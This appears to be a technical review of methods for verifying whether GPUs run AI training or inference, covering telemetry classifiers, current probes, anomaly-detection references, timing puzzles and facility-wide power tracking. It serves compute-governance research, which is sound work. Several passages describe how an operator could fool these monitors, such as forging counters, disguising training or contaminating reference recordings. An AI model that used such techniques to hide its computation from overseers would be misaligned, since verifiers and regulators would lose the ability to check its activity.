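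Accuracy barely fell with five-second windows, even though five readings are too few for most of the features that measure repetition. Much of the signal must therefore come from something simpler, perhaps how steadily the chip works. A training job keeps a GPU busy for as long as it runs, whereas a GPU serving one request at a time is idle between requests. The features include the share of time spent idle, which would capture this difference.

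That difference would be fragile, because a busy public service with continuous batching hardly pauses. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once as a notable gap in their workloads. Such serving is also probably the most common kind of inference in large data centers, and the kind a regulator would most need the classifier to recognize. The false-positive rate of 3.06% could be much higher for such services, or lower, and only a test on real ones would show which.

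The power readings seem accurate enough for this purpose. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML with a wall-socket meter on a desktop computer. Across 13 undisguised workloads, each additional watt in the NVML reading corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, with a typical error of 38 watts. However, they tested only one consumer GPU. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) examined the sensors in more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and proposed a standard procedure for accurate measurements, so a verifier should probably not assume the raw readings are accurate on every model.

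*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed counters, collected with the profiler Nsight Compute, to check which model is running. A customer who pays for a large model could use this to check whether the cloud company has substituted a small one. The code published with *Wave* searches for a model smaller than the promised size that could have produced the observed counter values, and rejects the company's claim if it finds one. Rahman and Tajdari put the accuracy of this approach at 87 to 93% for identifying types of inference, using 24 counters, and its overhead at the 1,200 to 5,300% mentioned earlier. With that much overhead, a verifier could check an occasional sample but could not monitor a working service. The accuracy isn't comparable with their own 98.2%, because telling one kind of inference from another is a different task.

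### When training is rare

Training made up a little over half of the windows in the experiment. In a data center that mostly serves customers, the share might be 1%. Of 10,000 windows, 100 would then come from training, and the classifier would catch about 99 of them. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303 windows. Of the 402 alarms, 99 would be correct, or roughly one in four.

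In general, if p is the share of windows that show training, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

With the published rates, this gives:

| Share of windows that show training | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 54% (about the share in the experiment) | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

If training makes up 1% of windows, then getting nine in ten alarms right would require a false-positive rate of about 0.11%, roughly 1/28 of the measured rate.

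Nobody seems to have published the real share of each kind of workload in a large data center. Test datasets can't supply it, because researchers choose how many examples of each kind to include. *TRACE artifact*, the code released from a study of what auditors can learn from data center telemetry, includes the caveat that its 20,284 synthetic cases "carry no base rate."

The false alarms are also not independent. A five-minute run yields 19 windows, and each shares half of its readings with the next. If the classifier misclassifies a program as training in one window, it will probably do so again in the next. The published rates imply about 380 false alarms in the experiment. Because 20 complete runs contain 380 windows, 20 misclassified runs out of 537 could in principle account for all of them.

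Correlated errors make it harder to improve the classifier by requiring repeated alarms. If errors were independent, a rule that required three alarms in a row would cut the false-positive rate from 3% to about 0.003%. With correlated errors, the rule might remove very few false alarms, because the program that caused the first would also cause the second and third. The correlation also makes the 26,496 windows much weaker evidence than the same number of independent windows would be. The effective sample size is closer to the 1,396 runs, or even to the 150 or so distinct programs behind them.

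False alarms are easier to investigate when they are correlated. A facility with 10,000 GPUs would produce 10,000 new windows every 15 seconds, and staff could not investigate 303 false alarms that often. But if most of them come from a few services that resemble training, staff can examine each service once and record the result. The amount of investigation then depends on how many different non-training programs resemble training, and the experiment included too few programs to estimate that well.

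### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the monitor an advantage. Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference because of the backward pass. An operator can redistribute this energy use or reduce it by training less, but cannot otherwise avoid it. They expect energy-based features to become more important as people learn to defeat the others.

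The argument is correct about energy per token, but the monitor measures power and doesn't count tokens. Each H100 working on a model with 8 billion weights at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Training takes 6 operations per weight for each token, so each chip processes about 8,300 tokens per second. Prefill takes 2, so each chip processes 25,000. If each chip draws 700 watts in both jobs, training uses 0.084 joules per token and prefill uses 0.028, which is the threefold difference. But over a 30-second window, each chip uses 21,000 joules in either job, so the readings look the same. Over a window of fixed length, total energy is just average power multiplied by time, so it adds no information to the power readings.

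The factor of three also holds only if energy depends on arithmetic alone, which isn't true in decode. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read all 16 gigabytes of weights. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it produces at most about 210 tokens per second. If it draws 350 watts (a guess, since its arithmetic units are mostly idle), each token takes about 1.7 joules, or 20 times as much as a token of training. Serving 32 users together lowers this to about 0.05 joules, somewhat less than training, before counting the energy for reading their caches. Inference can therefore use more or less energy per token than training, depending on how a company runs its service.

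Power is still a useful feature in practice. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training, as one would expect if decode leaves much of each chip idle. But this difference depends on how companies currently serve models, and larger batches, longer inputs and better software would all bring inference closer to full power.

The threefold difference would be useful if the verifier also knew how many tokens a service had processed, for example from billing records. It could then compare the energy the service should have needed with the energy the chips used. Energy use also sets an upper limit on how much computation of any kind took place, but that limit matters more when measuring the power of a whole facility.

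### Traffic between GPUs

The classifier detected training on several GPUs more easily than training on one. Even when the runs were disguised and of a type it had not learned from, it detected between 99.6% and 100% of them. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the way GPUs communicate during training.

Their largest training runs used a method in which each GPU permanently stores only a share of the model's weights. Before a GPU can compute a layer, it has to collect the missing weights from the others in an exchange called an AllGather. After the backward pass, the GPUs add up their gradients in a ReduceScatter, which gives each one only the part of the sum that it needs to update its own share. In simpler training, where every GPU has a complete copy of the model, each one needs the full sum. They get it from an AllReduce, which *ZipCCL* (2026), a paper on compressing this traffic, describes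 as a ReduceScatter followed by an AllGather.

The amounts are large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the data moved in an AllGather or a ReduceScatter as

(N − 1)/N × M

where N is the number of GPUs and M is the size of the data. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, M is 140 gigabytes. With eight GPUs, collecting all the weights once means that each GPU receives 122.5 gigabytes, and distributing the gradients takes about as much again if they are stored at the same precision. This happens at every training step.

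In inference, the weights don't change, so each GPU can load its share once and keep it. The GPUs exchange only the intermediate results for the tokens they are processing. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes these messages as small or medium in size and sensitive to delay. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few specialized parts of the network, one exchange moves a few megabytes. Training traffic also follows regular on-off patterns, according to *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025).

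*NIXT* (2026), a tool for monitoring communication, recorded the training of Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs. ReduceScatter accounted for 58.5% of the data and AllGather for 41.2%, and about 70% of the bytes traveled through network cards between servers. But *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* found that in models of 39 to 145 billion weights, more than 99% of the traffic came from splitting individual layers across GPUs, which companies also do for inference. Gradients can therefore be a very small part of training traffic, depending on how the developer divides the model, and a verifier who measured only the total volume might mostly see data of a kind that inference also produces. Some ways of splitting layers also use ReduceScatter and AllGather for intermediate results. The combination of operation, size and timing is a better clue than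 any one of them.

The classifier probably did not detect any of this directly, because none of its nine counters measures NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in one server. Rahman and Tajdari write that it learned to recognize AllGather and ReduceScatter traffic over NVLink, but the only traffic they recorded went over PCIe. Elsewhere in the paper, they list NVLink throughput as an extra signal that another NVIDIA tool could provide.

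An indirect effect is more plausible. While GPUs wait for each other's data, their arithmetic units are mostly idle and power drops, but NVML still counts a GPU as busy if it is running a program that only moves data. High utilization with dips in power could therefore indicate that GPUs are exchanging data. The runs on several GPUs may also have stood out for an unrelated reason, such as the size of the models. The high detection rates are valid either way, but the explanation for them is untested. Recording NVLink traffic in the same experiment would be an easy way to check it.

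The explanation matters because these runs used at most eight GPUs in one server, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands across many servers. If the classifier recognizes training by its gradient exchanges, training should still be recognizable at that scale. Rahman and Tajdari think this is likely because of the communication that large-scale training requires, though they expect evasion to work differently across many servers. If the classifier instead relies on some peculiarity of eight-GPU machines, the result may not hold for larger runs.

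### Protecting the readings

All of these results depend on the readings being genuine, which a regulator cannot assume when the company it is watching owns the chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Rahman acknowledges the same weakness in a Manifund project proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, and plans to replace the software readings with separate sensors.

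Rahman and Tajdari specify three protections that would make NVML readings usable against an owner:

- The monitor reads the counters through a path that the owner's software cannot alter, for example from a protected area next to the GPU's firmware.
- The chip signs each reading with a key built into its hardware. The signed message also includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so the owner can't send in an old recording of permitted work.
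- The machine checks the monitoring program when it starts, so the owner can't install a version that labels everything as inference.

All three are needed, because a valid signature on a false reading is useless, and so is a genuine reading sent to a corrupted classifier.

Protecting a chip's counters from forgery is a hardware security problem. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which encrypts work on the GPU, has also been broken at low cost, and NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what the mode is meant to protect against. A government that wanted to hide a training run would have physical access to the chips and plenty of time to attack them. An external probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used avoids the problem of forged counters, but someone then has to protect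 the probe.

### Timing tests on an untrusted chip

Monfared and colleagues ask what a verifier could learn without trusting the chip or the computer around it. They give the chip a task whose answer is easy to check, then time the response. A GPU busy with other work will respond more slowly.

In one version, the puzzle is to find an input to a scrambling function that produces a sufficiently small output, which the chip can only do by trial and error. If the chip makes R attempts per second and each succeeds with probability p, the average wait is 1/(Rp) seconds. Individual waits vary widely, so the verifier can't conclude anything from one slow answer and instead adds up the times for many puzzles. With 20 puzzles and a 5% false-alarm rate, the statistical test that Monfared and colleagues describe rejects a chip whose total time is more than about 39% above the expected total.

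Other versions target particular parts of the chip. One uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same specialized circuits that AI models use. Another uses calculations whose steps must run in order, which gives much more consistent times.

The experiments ran language models on the same GPU as the puzzles. On a T4, a small data center GPU, puzzle answers took longer when a model occupying about 2 gigabytes of memory was also running, and longer still with one occupying about 9. The matrix version showed the same pattern on an H100. All the continuous tests used extra power and noticeably slowed the models, which is a serious drawback for a company paying for the chips.

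The memory test takes less compute. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with incompressible random data. At unpredictable moments, it sends a new random number and asks for a result that depends on reading the data in a scattered order. The answer comes quickly if the data is still on the chip. If the operator has moved it to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, every access has to cross the much slower PCIe link. In testing, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. The test detected a model with 72 billion weights this way because the model and the random data could not both fit in the chip's memory.

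Monfared and colleagues propose adding a calculation whose rounding errors depend on the GPU model, to stop the operator from answering with a different machine. An H100 and an older chip give slightly different results, but the calculation can't distinguish one H100 from another.

These tests measure how busy a chip is and how much of its memory is free, but they don't identify the type of work. Monfared and colleagues ran only inference alongside the puzzles and did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates. A verifier could use the tests to check that a chip declared idle is idle, or that one reserved for a small model is not running a large one.

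The memory test might also restrict training even if it can't be used to detect it. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, the random data leaves about 20 free. That is enough to hold the training state of a model with about 1.1 billion weights, at 18 bytes per weight, or a model with about 10 billion weights for inference, at two bytes per weight. But the random data fills three quarters of the memory on an expensive chip, which few operators would accept except under a treaty.

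### Agents in these experiments

Rahman and Tajdari describe no agent loops, in which a model calls tools and receives the results. Their inference runs cover language models from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3, along with image and speech models. Their classifier can only label a window as training, inference or other work, so the most accurate label it could give an agent is "inference."

Even that label isn't certain. If the server hasn't kept a coding agent's KV cache, the GPU does a long prefill at every turn, and of the kinds of inference, prefill came closest to training in its ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. But the GPU may sit idle while the agent's tools run, which should make the readings look less like training. The readings from a GPU serving only one agent could therefore alternate between resembling training and looking idle, and a 30-second window might contain some of both.

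## A current probe on one GPU, and checking work against a declaration

An owner who controls a GPU's software can forge its counters more easily than the current in its supply cable. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured that current with a probe the verifier would own. Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether the current reveals what type of work the GPU is doing. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested whether it reveals work the operator has not declared.

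### Recording the current

Both studies used a single NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data center GPU that Amodo Design, a company, hosts for security research. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped the probe around the positive wires of the GPU's supply cable and took five-second recordings at about 10 million samples a second. They made ten recordings of each workload, 930 in total.

| Category | Recordings | What ran |
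|---|---|---|
| Training | 510 | 17 language models, each trained in three ways |
| Inference | 170 | The same 17 models |
| Non-AI work | 250 | 25 workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms, matrix multiplication and an idle GPU |

The models had between 4 and 21 billion weights. All the training was fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further and has the same three parts as training from scratch. One version updated every weight after each batch. Another added up gradients over several batches before each update. The third used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

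For each model, the inference runs used the same batch size and text length (512 tokens) as ordinary training, so any difference between the recordings should come from the backward pass and the optimizer update. To match the runs this closely, Gargiulo and Kulp limited inference to forward passes over whole texts, which is essentially prefill. This makes the test demanding, because prefill is hard to tell from training, but the recordings leave out decode, which is much of what a GPU does when it serves customers.

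### Sorting the recordings

The classifier uses 30 features of each recording, none of which depends on how large the current is. Most describe how much the current varies at low frequencies compared with high ones. The rest describe the current's pattern over time, such as how often the GPU switches between active and quiet periods.

Ignoring the size of the current probably loses little information. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) published power readings from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on several NVIDIA GPUs in *LLM-PowerTrace*. In both kinds of work, a heavier load raised power only until the GPU approached its limit. After that, extra work took more time instead of more power. Two fully loaded GPUs can therefore draw about the same power while running quite different workloads.

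Like Rahman and Tajdari's recommended version, the classifier uses one random forest to find AI work and a second to find training. Gargiulo and Kulp also used a five-group test, but they kept all the recordings of one model in the same group, so they always tested the classifier on models it had not been trained on. Accuracy was 97%, or roughly 30 errors in 930 recordings. A program that labeled every recording "training" would have scored 55%.

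They also report a macro-F1 score of 0.955. The F1 score for one category combines its recall, R, with its precision, P, the share of recordings given that label that deserved it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three categories' F1 scores, so the 170 inference recordings count as much as the 510 training recordings. It is slightly lower than accuracy, which suggests errors were more common in the smaller categories.

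Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2%, but this cannot be compared directly with the 97% because they separated two categories, not three. Their average over unfamiliar disguises was 95.2%, or 92.2% with disguises whose designers could inspect the classifier, not 98.2% as Gargiulo and Kulp state.

Kimpson repeated the analysis on the published recordings, using 25 features and about 200,000 samples a second, and got an accuracy of 91% and a macro-F1 of 0.891. The lower sampling rate probably doesn't explain the gap, since Gargiulo and Kulp still reached about 95% at similar rates. The method works when someone else repeats the analysis, but its exact accuracy seems to depend on details of the features and processing.

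### Why the useful signal is slow

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded fast enough to capture variations of several million cycles a second, but almost none of the useful signal is that fast. Less than 0.5% of the variation in the current is above 20,000 cycles a second (20 kHz) in the forward pass, the backward pass and inference, compared with about 1.5% in the optimizer update. The phases differ most clearly below 200 cycles a second.

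They measured this range rather than deriving it, but the pace of the work probably explains it. Their 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model took 1.24 seconds to process two batches and update its weights. The forward pass accounts for about a third of the arithmetic, so it takes roughly 0.2 seconds per batch. The model has 40 layers, so the GPU finishes one about every 5 milliseconds, or 200 a second. Each layer has perhaps a dozen large operations, most lasting a fraction of a millisecond, so a few thousand run each second. At 20 kHz, events are only 50 microseconds apart. Some GPU programs are that short, but the voltage regulators and capacitors between the chip and the cable probably smooth out much of their effect.

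A verifier can therefore use a much slower and cheaper recorder. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings to about 38,000 samples a second, which preserves only frequencies below 19 kHz, accuracy fell by two percentage points to just under 95%. At two bytes per sample, continuous recording would produce about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day at the full rate and less than 7 gigabytes at the slower rate.

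Even this slow signal is too fast for the GPU's own power sensor. Wang and colleagues read NVIDIA's sensors ten times a second and warn that changes shorter than 100 milliseconds do not show up properly. The on-chip readings blur together individual layers and updates that a probe on the cable can pick up.

### The mark of the optimizer update

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update is the most distinctive feature of training. The current fluctuates much less during the update than during the passes before and after it.

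The cause is the memory bottleneck that leaves the arithmetic units with little to do. *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving memory during training, counts about a dozen arithmetic operations per weight in the update. For each weight, the chip also has to read and write a gradient, two running averages and the weight itself. At two bytes per read or write, that comes to 16 bytes, so the update does about 0.75 operations per byte. By its published specifications, an H200 could do about 200 operations in the time it takes to move one byte.

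The update also lasts long enough to notice. For a model with 8 billion weights, it moves 128 gigabytes, which takes an H200 at least 27 milliseconds at its full memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. Kukreja and colleagues trained a model of this size on one H200, using a single 512-token text, and a complete step took 134 to 167 milliseconds with two standard versions of the optimizer. At those speeds, the quiet interval would fill about a sixth of each step or more and recur six or seven times a second. Larger batches lengthen the two passes but not the update, so the update becomes a smaller part of the step.

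An update that fills only a tiny part of a recording hardly changes features calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a separate test that looks for the update directly. It calculates the strength of the fluctuations in the current from moment to moment and compares the quietest 20 milliseconds with the typical level:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median level)

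The depth is close to 0 if the GPU runs only forward and backward passes and rises toward 1 when the fluctuations nearly stop. Fluctuations are also small on an idle GPU, but they are mostly high-frequency noise, so the test also requires more than half of the variation that remains during the dip to lie below 10 kHz. The classifier detected between 48% and 100% of recordings of training under disguises it had not learned from, depending on the disguise and the model, and the extra test raised the lower figure to 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the depth threshold so that the test caused no false alarms on their own recordings, but it caused a few on recordings they held back.

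The evidence so far suggests that the test won't confuse the update with decode, although both are limited by memory speed and the collection leaves out decode. Kimpson applied classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings to a GPU running continuous decode, and they labeled none of it as training.

A server that alternates between prefill and decode is harder to rule out. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, prefill draws high power briefly and decode draws less for longer. If a server always has the same number of requests in progress and the answers have similar lengths, the requests tend to finish and be replaced together, so the alternation becomes regular. Inference then has a characteristic frequency, although Kimpson and colleagues assumed in their work on facility power that it has none. Nobody seems to have tested whether Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier would mistake this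 rhythm for training.

### Comparing the current with declared work

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had to learn from examples of training workloads. Kimpson instead tested the signature approach that Scher and Thiergart proposed, which needs only recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tried this approach with signals from outside the chip.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs over several days. The recordings are continuous, so training can start and stop in the middle of other work, as it might in practice. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. Other runs contained undisguised training, training hidden in several ways, and non-AI work.

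The software cuts each recording into five-second windows, calculates 25 features for each, and gives each window an anomaly score. The score comes from an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that learned only from declared work. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the windows at a random value of that feature, and continues until it has separated them from one another. An ordinary window sits among many similar ones, so it takes many splits to isolate, while an unusual one soon ends up alone. The usual formula is

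score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is the number one would expect for a typical window, about 10 with the settings Kimpson used. A typical window scores 0.5, and a higher score means that the window looks less like the declared work.

To set the threshold for flagging a window, Kimpson scored recordings of declared decode and idle from a different day and chose the value that 95% of their windows stayed below. The threshold was 0.629, so the monitor flags a window if the trees isolate it in fewer than about seven splits.

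The monitor scores a new, overlapping window every second and raises an alarm when three of the last five scores are above the threshold. The alarm ends after five scores in a row fall below the threshold. This removes isolated errors but not correlated ones.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds. That is shorter than one window, so the score must rise above the threshold when training fills only a small part of the window. The monitor still found every episode when Kimpson varied the share of calibration windows above the threshold from 1% to 10%, or made the alarm rule looser or stricter.

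During 8.8 hours of declared work on the same day, the monitor raised one false alarm. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if that rate held, a single GPU would produce nearly three false alarms a day, and a facility with 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000.

Most of the 8.8 hours came from an idle GPU. Only 28 minutes were inference, all of it decode, and the monitor raised no alarms during them. If false alarms occur at random at a constant rate, seeing none in T hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T per hour. For 28 minutes that limit is 6.3 an hour, so the true rate on inference could be anywhere from zero to more than a hundred a day.

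Kimpson also trained a conventional classifier on labeled examples from the same GPU. It too detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode. Its threshold was fragile because the classifier gave nearly all the declared windows a score of exactly zero. That put the threshold at zero, so a single tree out of 500 could be enough to flag a window. The two methods performed similarly, but the experiment favored the classifier, because a real verifier would have to train it on different chips from the ones it monitors.

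The signature check had a narrow margin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only because the first window of each decode run was unusual. In the run of hidden training that most resembled declared work, the lowest score was 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from random resamples of the calibration recordings, it rose as high as 0.641, just below that score.

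### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends on reference recordings that verifiers have to make on the operator's own chips, where the operator controls the software. The verifiers might overlook a type of permitted work, or the operator might secretly run training during the recording. Kimpson tested both problems and distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong with the reference. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work.

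The reference has two parts. The first trains the trees to recognize declared work, and the second sets the threshold. The monitor fails differently depending on which part is wrong.

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Idle and prefill missing from both parts | Most episodes began with the alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
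| Idle and prefill missing from the first part, idle present in the second | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training mixed into either part | Missed once there was enough of it | No added alarms | Silent |

The third row is the most surprising, because the monitor fails even though the recordings used to set it up are honest. The trees learned only from decode, so they score an idle GPU as highly unusual. Idle recordings make up half of the set that determines the threshold, which raises it to 0.786, and all the hidden training scores below that. The failure comes from adding permitted work to the second part without adding the same kind of work to the first.

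Training mixed into the reference has a similar effect. In the first part, the trees are fitted to treat training as normal, and in the second, the training raises the threshold. A fairly small share of training can be enough to do this, so verifiers need a way to be sure that none takes place while they record the reference. Kimpson compares this to a problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but first have to establish that the template came from a real warhead.

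A silent monitor and a working one look the same when no training is running. To tell them apart, the verifier has to run known training and check that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of such training, while the silent monitor in the third row flagged 0.17%. So the signature check can be built without examples of training, but a verifier still needs some to test it.

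Testing a monitor on an obvious case may not be enough. Kimpson found that a contaminated monitor could flag more than 99% of undisguised training, which looks very different from declared inference, while missing the hidden training that most resembled declared work. The known test cases have to be about as hard to detect as the cases the verifier is worried about.

The recordings should also cover several days. The full reference flagged only 5 of 850 windows of decode across the five days of the experiment. But references that Kimpson built from a few minutes of a single run flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Something about the GPU or its surroundings evidently changes from day to day, so a reference made in one visit would cause more false alarms on other days.

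### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU did something unlike the declared work, not that it was training or that the work was forbidden. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. The conventional classifier correctly raised no alarm on the same work because it is designed to detect only training.

A higher score does not mean that training is more likely either. The trees' splits all fall within the range of the declared work, so anything well outside that range ends up in the same few outer branches, however far outside it is. This is probably why training and non-AI work received nearly the same scores.

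Even if the work is training, an alarm does not show that a model has changed. In some of Kimpson's runs, the GPU ran the training steps but discarded every update, so the model stayed the same. The monitor still flagged every window from those runs.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake in the declaration or had a good reason to depart from it. An agreement could make undeclared work itself a violation by requiring operators to declare everything they run. Under a treaty that banned only large training runs, inspectors would also have to find out what the undeclared work was.

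Likewise, the absence of an alarm indicates only that the work resembled something in the declaration. If an operator declared a chatbot and ran an agent on the same model, the monitor would raise an alarm only if the agent loaded the GPU differently. Neither study tested whether it would.

A classifier's alarm indicates training, but it can be wrong about permitted work that the classifier has not learned from. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to the new recordings. The version that had also learned from disguised training caught all three runs that hid training alongside declared inference, but it also labeled 100% of the declared prefill as training. The version that had learned only from ordinary recordings labeled 2.4% of the prefill as training, but completely missed one of the three hidden training runs.

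Disguised training is designed to resemble inference, so learning to recognize it probably shifted the first version's boundary between training and inference too far toward inference. As a result, it mistook the prefill of Kimpson's much smaller model for training. A verifier could not have predicted this from the classifier's score on its own data, and would almost constantly accuse a company of secret training if the company's service spent much of its time reading long documents.

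*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reverses the signature check by using training runs as the reference. A close match would help an operator prove that a declared training run took place, but a poor match gives little evidence of what the work was.

### How far the results reach

Both studies used one GPU of one type, but a verifier would have to monitor thousands working together. Gargiulo and Kulp are hopeful that their results will carry over to other chips, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did. Kimpson's probe also missed any current that reached the GPU through its slot on the circuit board instead of the cable.

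The model in Kimpson's study has 168 million weights, which is very small by current standards. At 16 bytes per weight, its optimizer update moves about 2.7 gigabytes, which takes an H200 about 0.6 milliseconds. The same update takes nearly 50 times as long for a model with 8 billion weights, so the two experiments cover quite different time scales. Neither comes close to a frontier training run, in which GPUs also spend time waiting for data from each other.

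The operators in these tests were also less resourceful than a government might be. No operator in Kimpson's study adapted the hidden training to the detector, and the recordings don't include the type of disguise that had worked best in earlier studies. Kimpson measured detection of most types of hidden training on the development recordings. Only the false-alarm rates and the 188 episodes come from a day set aside for testing, and that day included no declared prefill.

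The declared work was also much simpler than a real service. Wang and colleagues found that the timing of requests affected the pattern of power draw more than anything else they varied, including the model and the GPU. When requests arrived sparsely or in bursts, the GPUs went idle between them, and the sharpest one-second changes in power were about twenty times as large as under steady load. A company's traffic changes in this way between day and night, even when its declared work stays the same. The reference would presumably have to cover quiet and busy periods for every model the company serves. Kimpson did not test how much recording that would take, or whether a reference broad enough to accept this variation would still exclude training.

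## Power measured for a whole facility

A meter on a building's power supply can show what thousands of GPUs are doing together, which a probe on one GPU cannot. Baker and colleagues estimate that a few standard electricity meters could measure an entire AI data center, while measuring every chip precisely might mean redesigning the servers to fit a device for each of thousands of chips. But to find the AI chips' share of the total, a verifier has to estimate the power everything else uses and subtract it, which adds error. Inspectors may also have to check for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

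Kimpson and colleagues detected nearly all large training runs in simulated facility power data. But the same researchers showed in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) that a power reading alone can rule out very little undeclared computation.

### The rhythm of synchronous training

In synchronous training, all the GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging gradients nearly in step, so their changes in power add up. If 10,000 GPUs each draw 200 watts less at the same moment, the building's power drops by 2 megawatts. If each GPU's power rose and fell at random times instead, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically fluctuate by only about 20 kilowatts, because the sum of independent changes grows with the square root of the number of GPUs.

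The swings in power can be very large. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI training, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating.

Kimpson and colleagues generated their training traces with a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which examines whether such power swings could destabilize the electricity grid. In this model, each training run has its own typical frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second (Hz). The GPUs compute for 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% on average while they communicate. The drop in *EasyRider* is 80%, so the simulated rhythm may be harder to detect than some real ones.

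Ko and Zhu took these values from published measurements of GPUs and data centers, but they had no public measurements of the newest facilities to check the model against. Researchers often scale up from measurements of smaller systems instead. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), for example, recorded the power of training and inference on H100s ten times a second, then used a model to estimate the power of a whole facility.

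*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a yearlong grid record from Dominion, a utility that serves many data centers in Virginia. The record contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem in the grid, but it came from the data centers' workload. So a workload's rhythm can remain detectable after passing through a facility's power equipment. However, the record does not establish that the workload was training, and 0.40 Hz is slightly below Ko and Zhu's range.

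### Why the rhythm drifts

If every cycle took exactly the same time, the rhythm would appear as a sharp peak in the power spectrum, which shows how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency. Standard tests could find that peak easily. But cycle times can vary, because every step waits for the slowest GPU and one faulty component can slow the whole job.

Many of these slowdowns persist. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports of overheated GPUs, congested network links and busy CPUs that cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes shift the speed by another 1 to 2% over a day. They therefore added a slow drift in frequency to Ko and Zhu's model, which already included random variation of about 10% from one cycle to the next. The frequency drifts away from its typical value and gradually returns, staying partly correlated with its earlier values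 for about 50 cycles.

The drift spreads the peak over many frequencies. A run that starts at 0.9 Hz and later slows to 0.7 Hz has a strong rhythm at every moment, but over five minutes neither frequency stands out as much as a steady one would.

### How the tracker follows it

Kimpson and colleagues tracked the rhythm's frequency over time with a method borrowed from passive sonar, where operators listen for the changing hum of a ship's engine, and from searches for gravitational waves. The method uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the most likely sequence of hidden states, in this case the frequency at each moment.

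The tracker takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures the strength of the fluctuations in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then compares each bin with the median bin in the same frame:

L = ln(strength of the bin / median strength in the frame)

A bin at the median level scores 0, and one that is 7.4 times as strong scores 2.

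Next, the tracker looks for a path that passes through one bin per frame. It wants bins with high scores, but it also wants the frequency to change slowly, so it subtracts a penalty for every bin the path moves between frames. The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the number of the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and λ is the penalty, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. Moving by one bin therefore pays off if the new bin is at least 2.7 times as strong as the old one, or if the move leads to stronger bins later.

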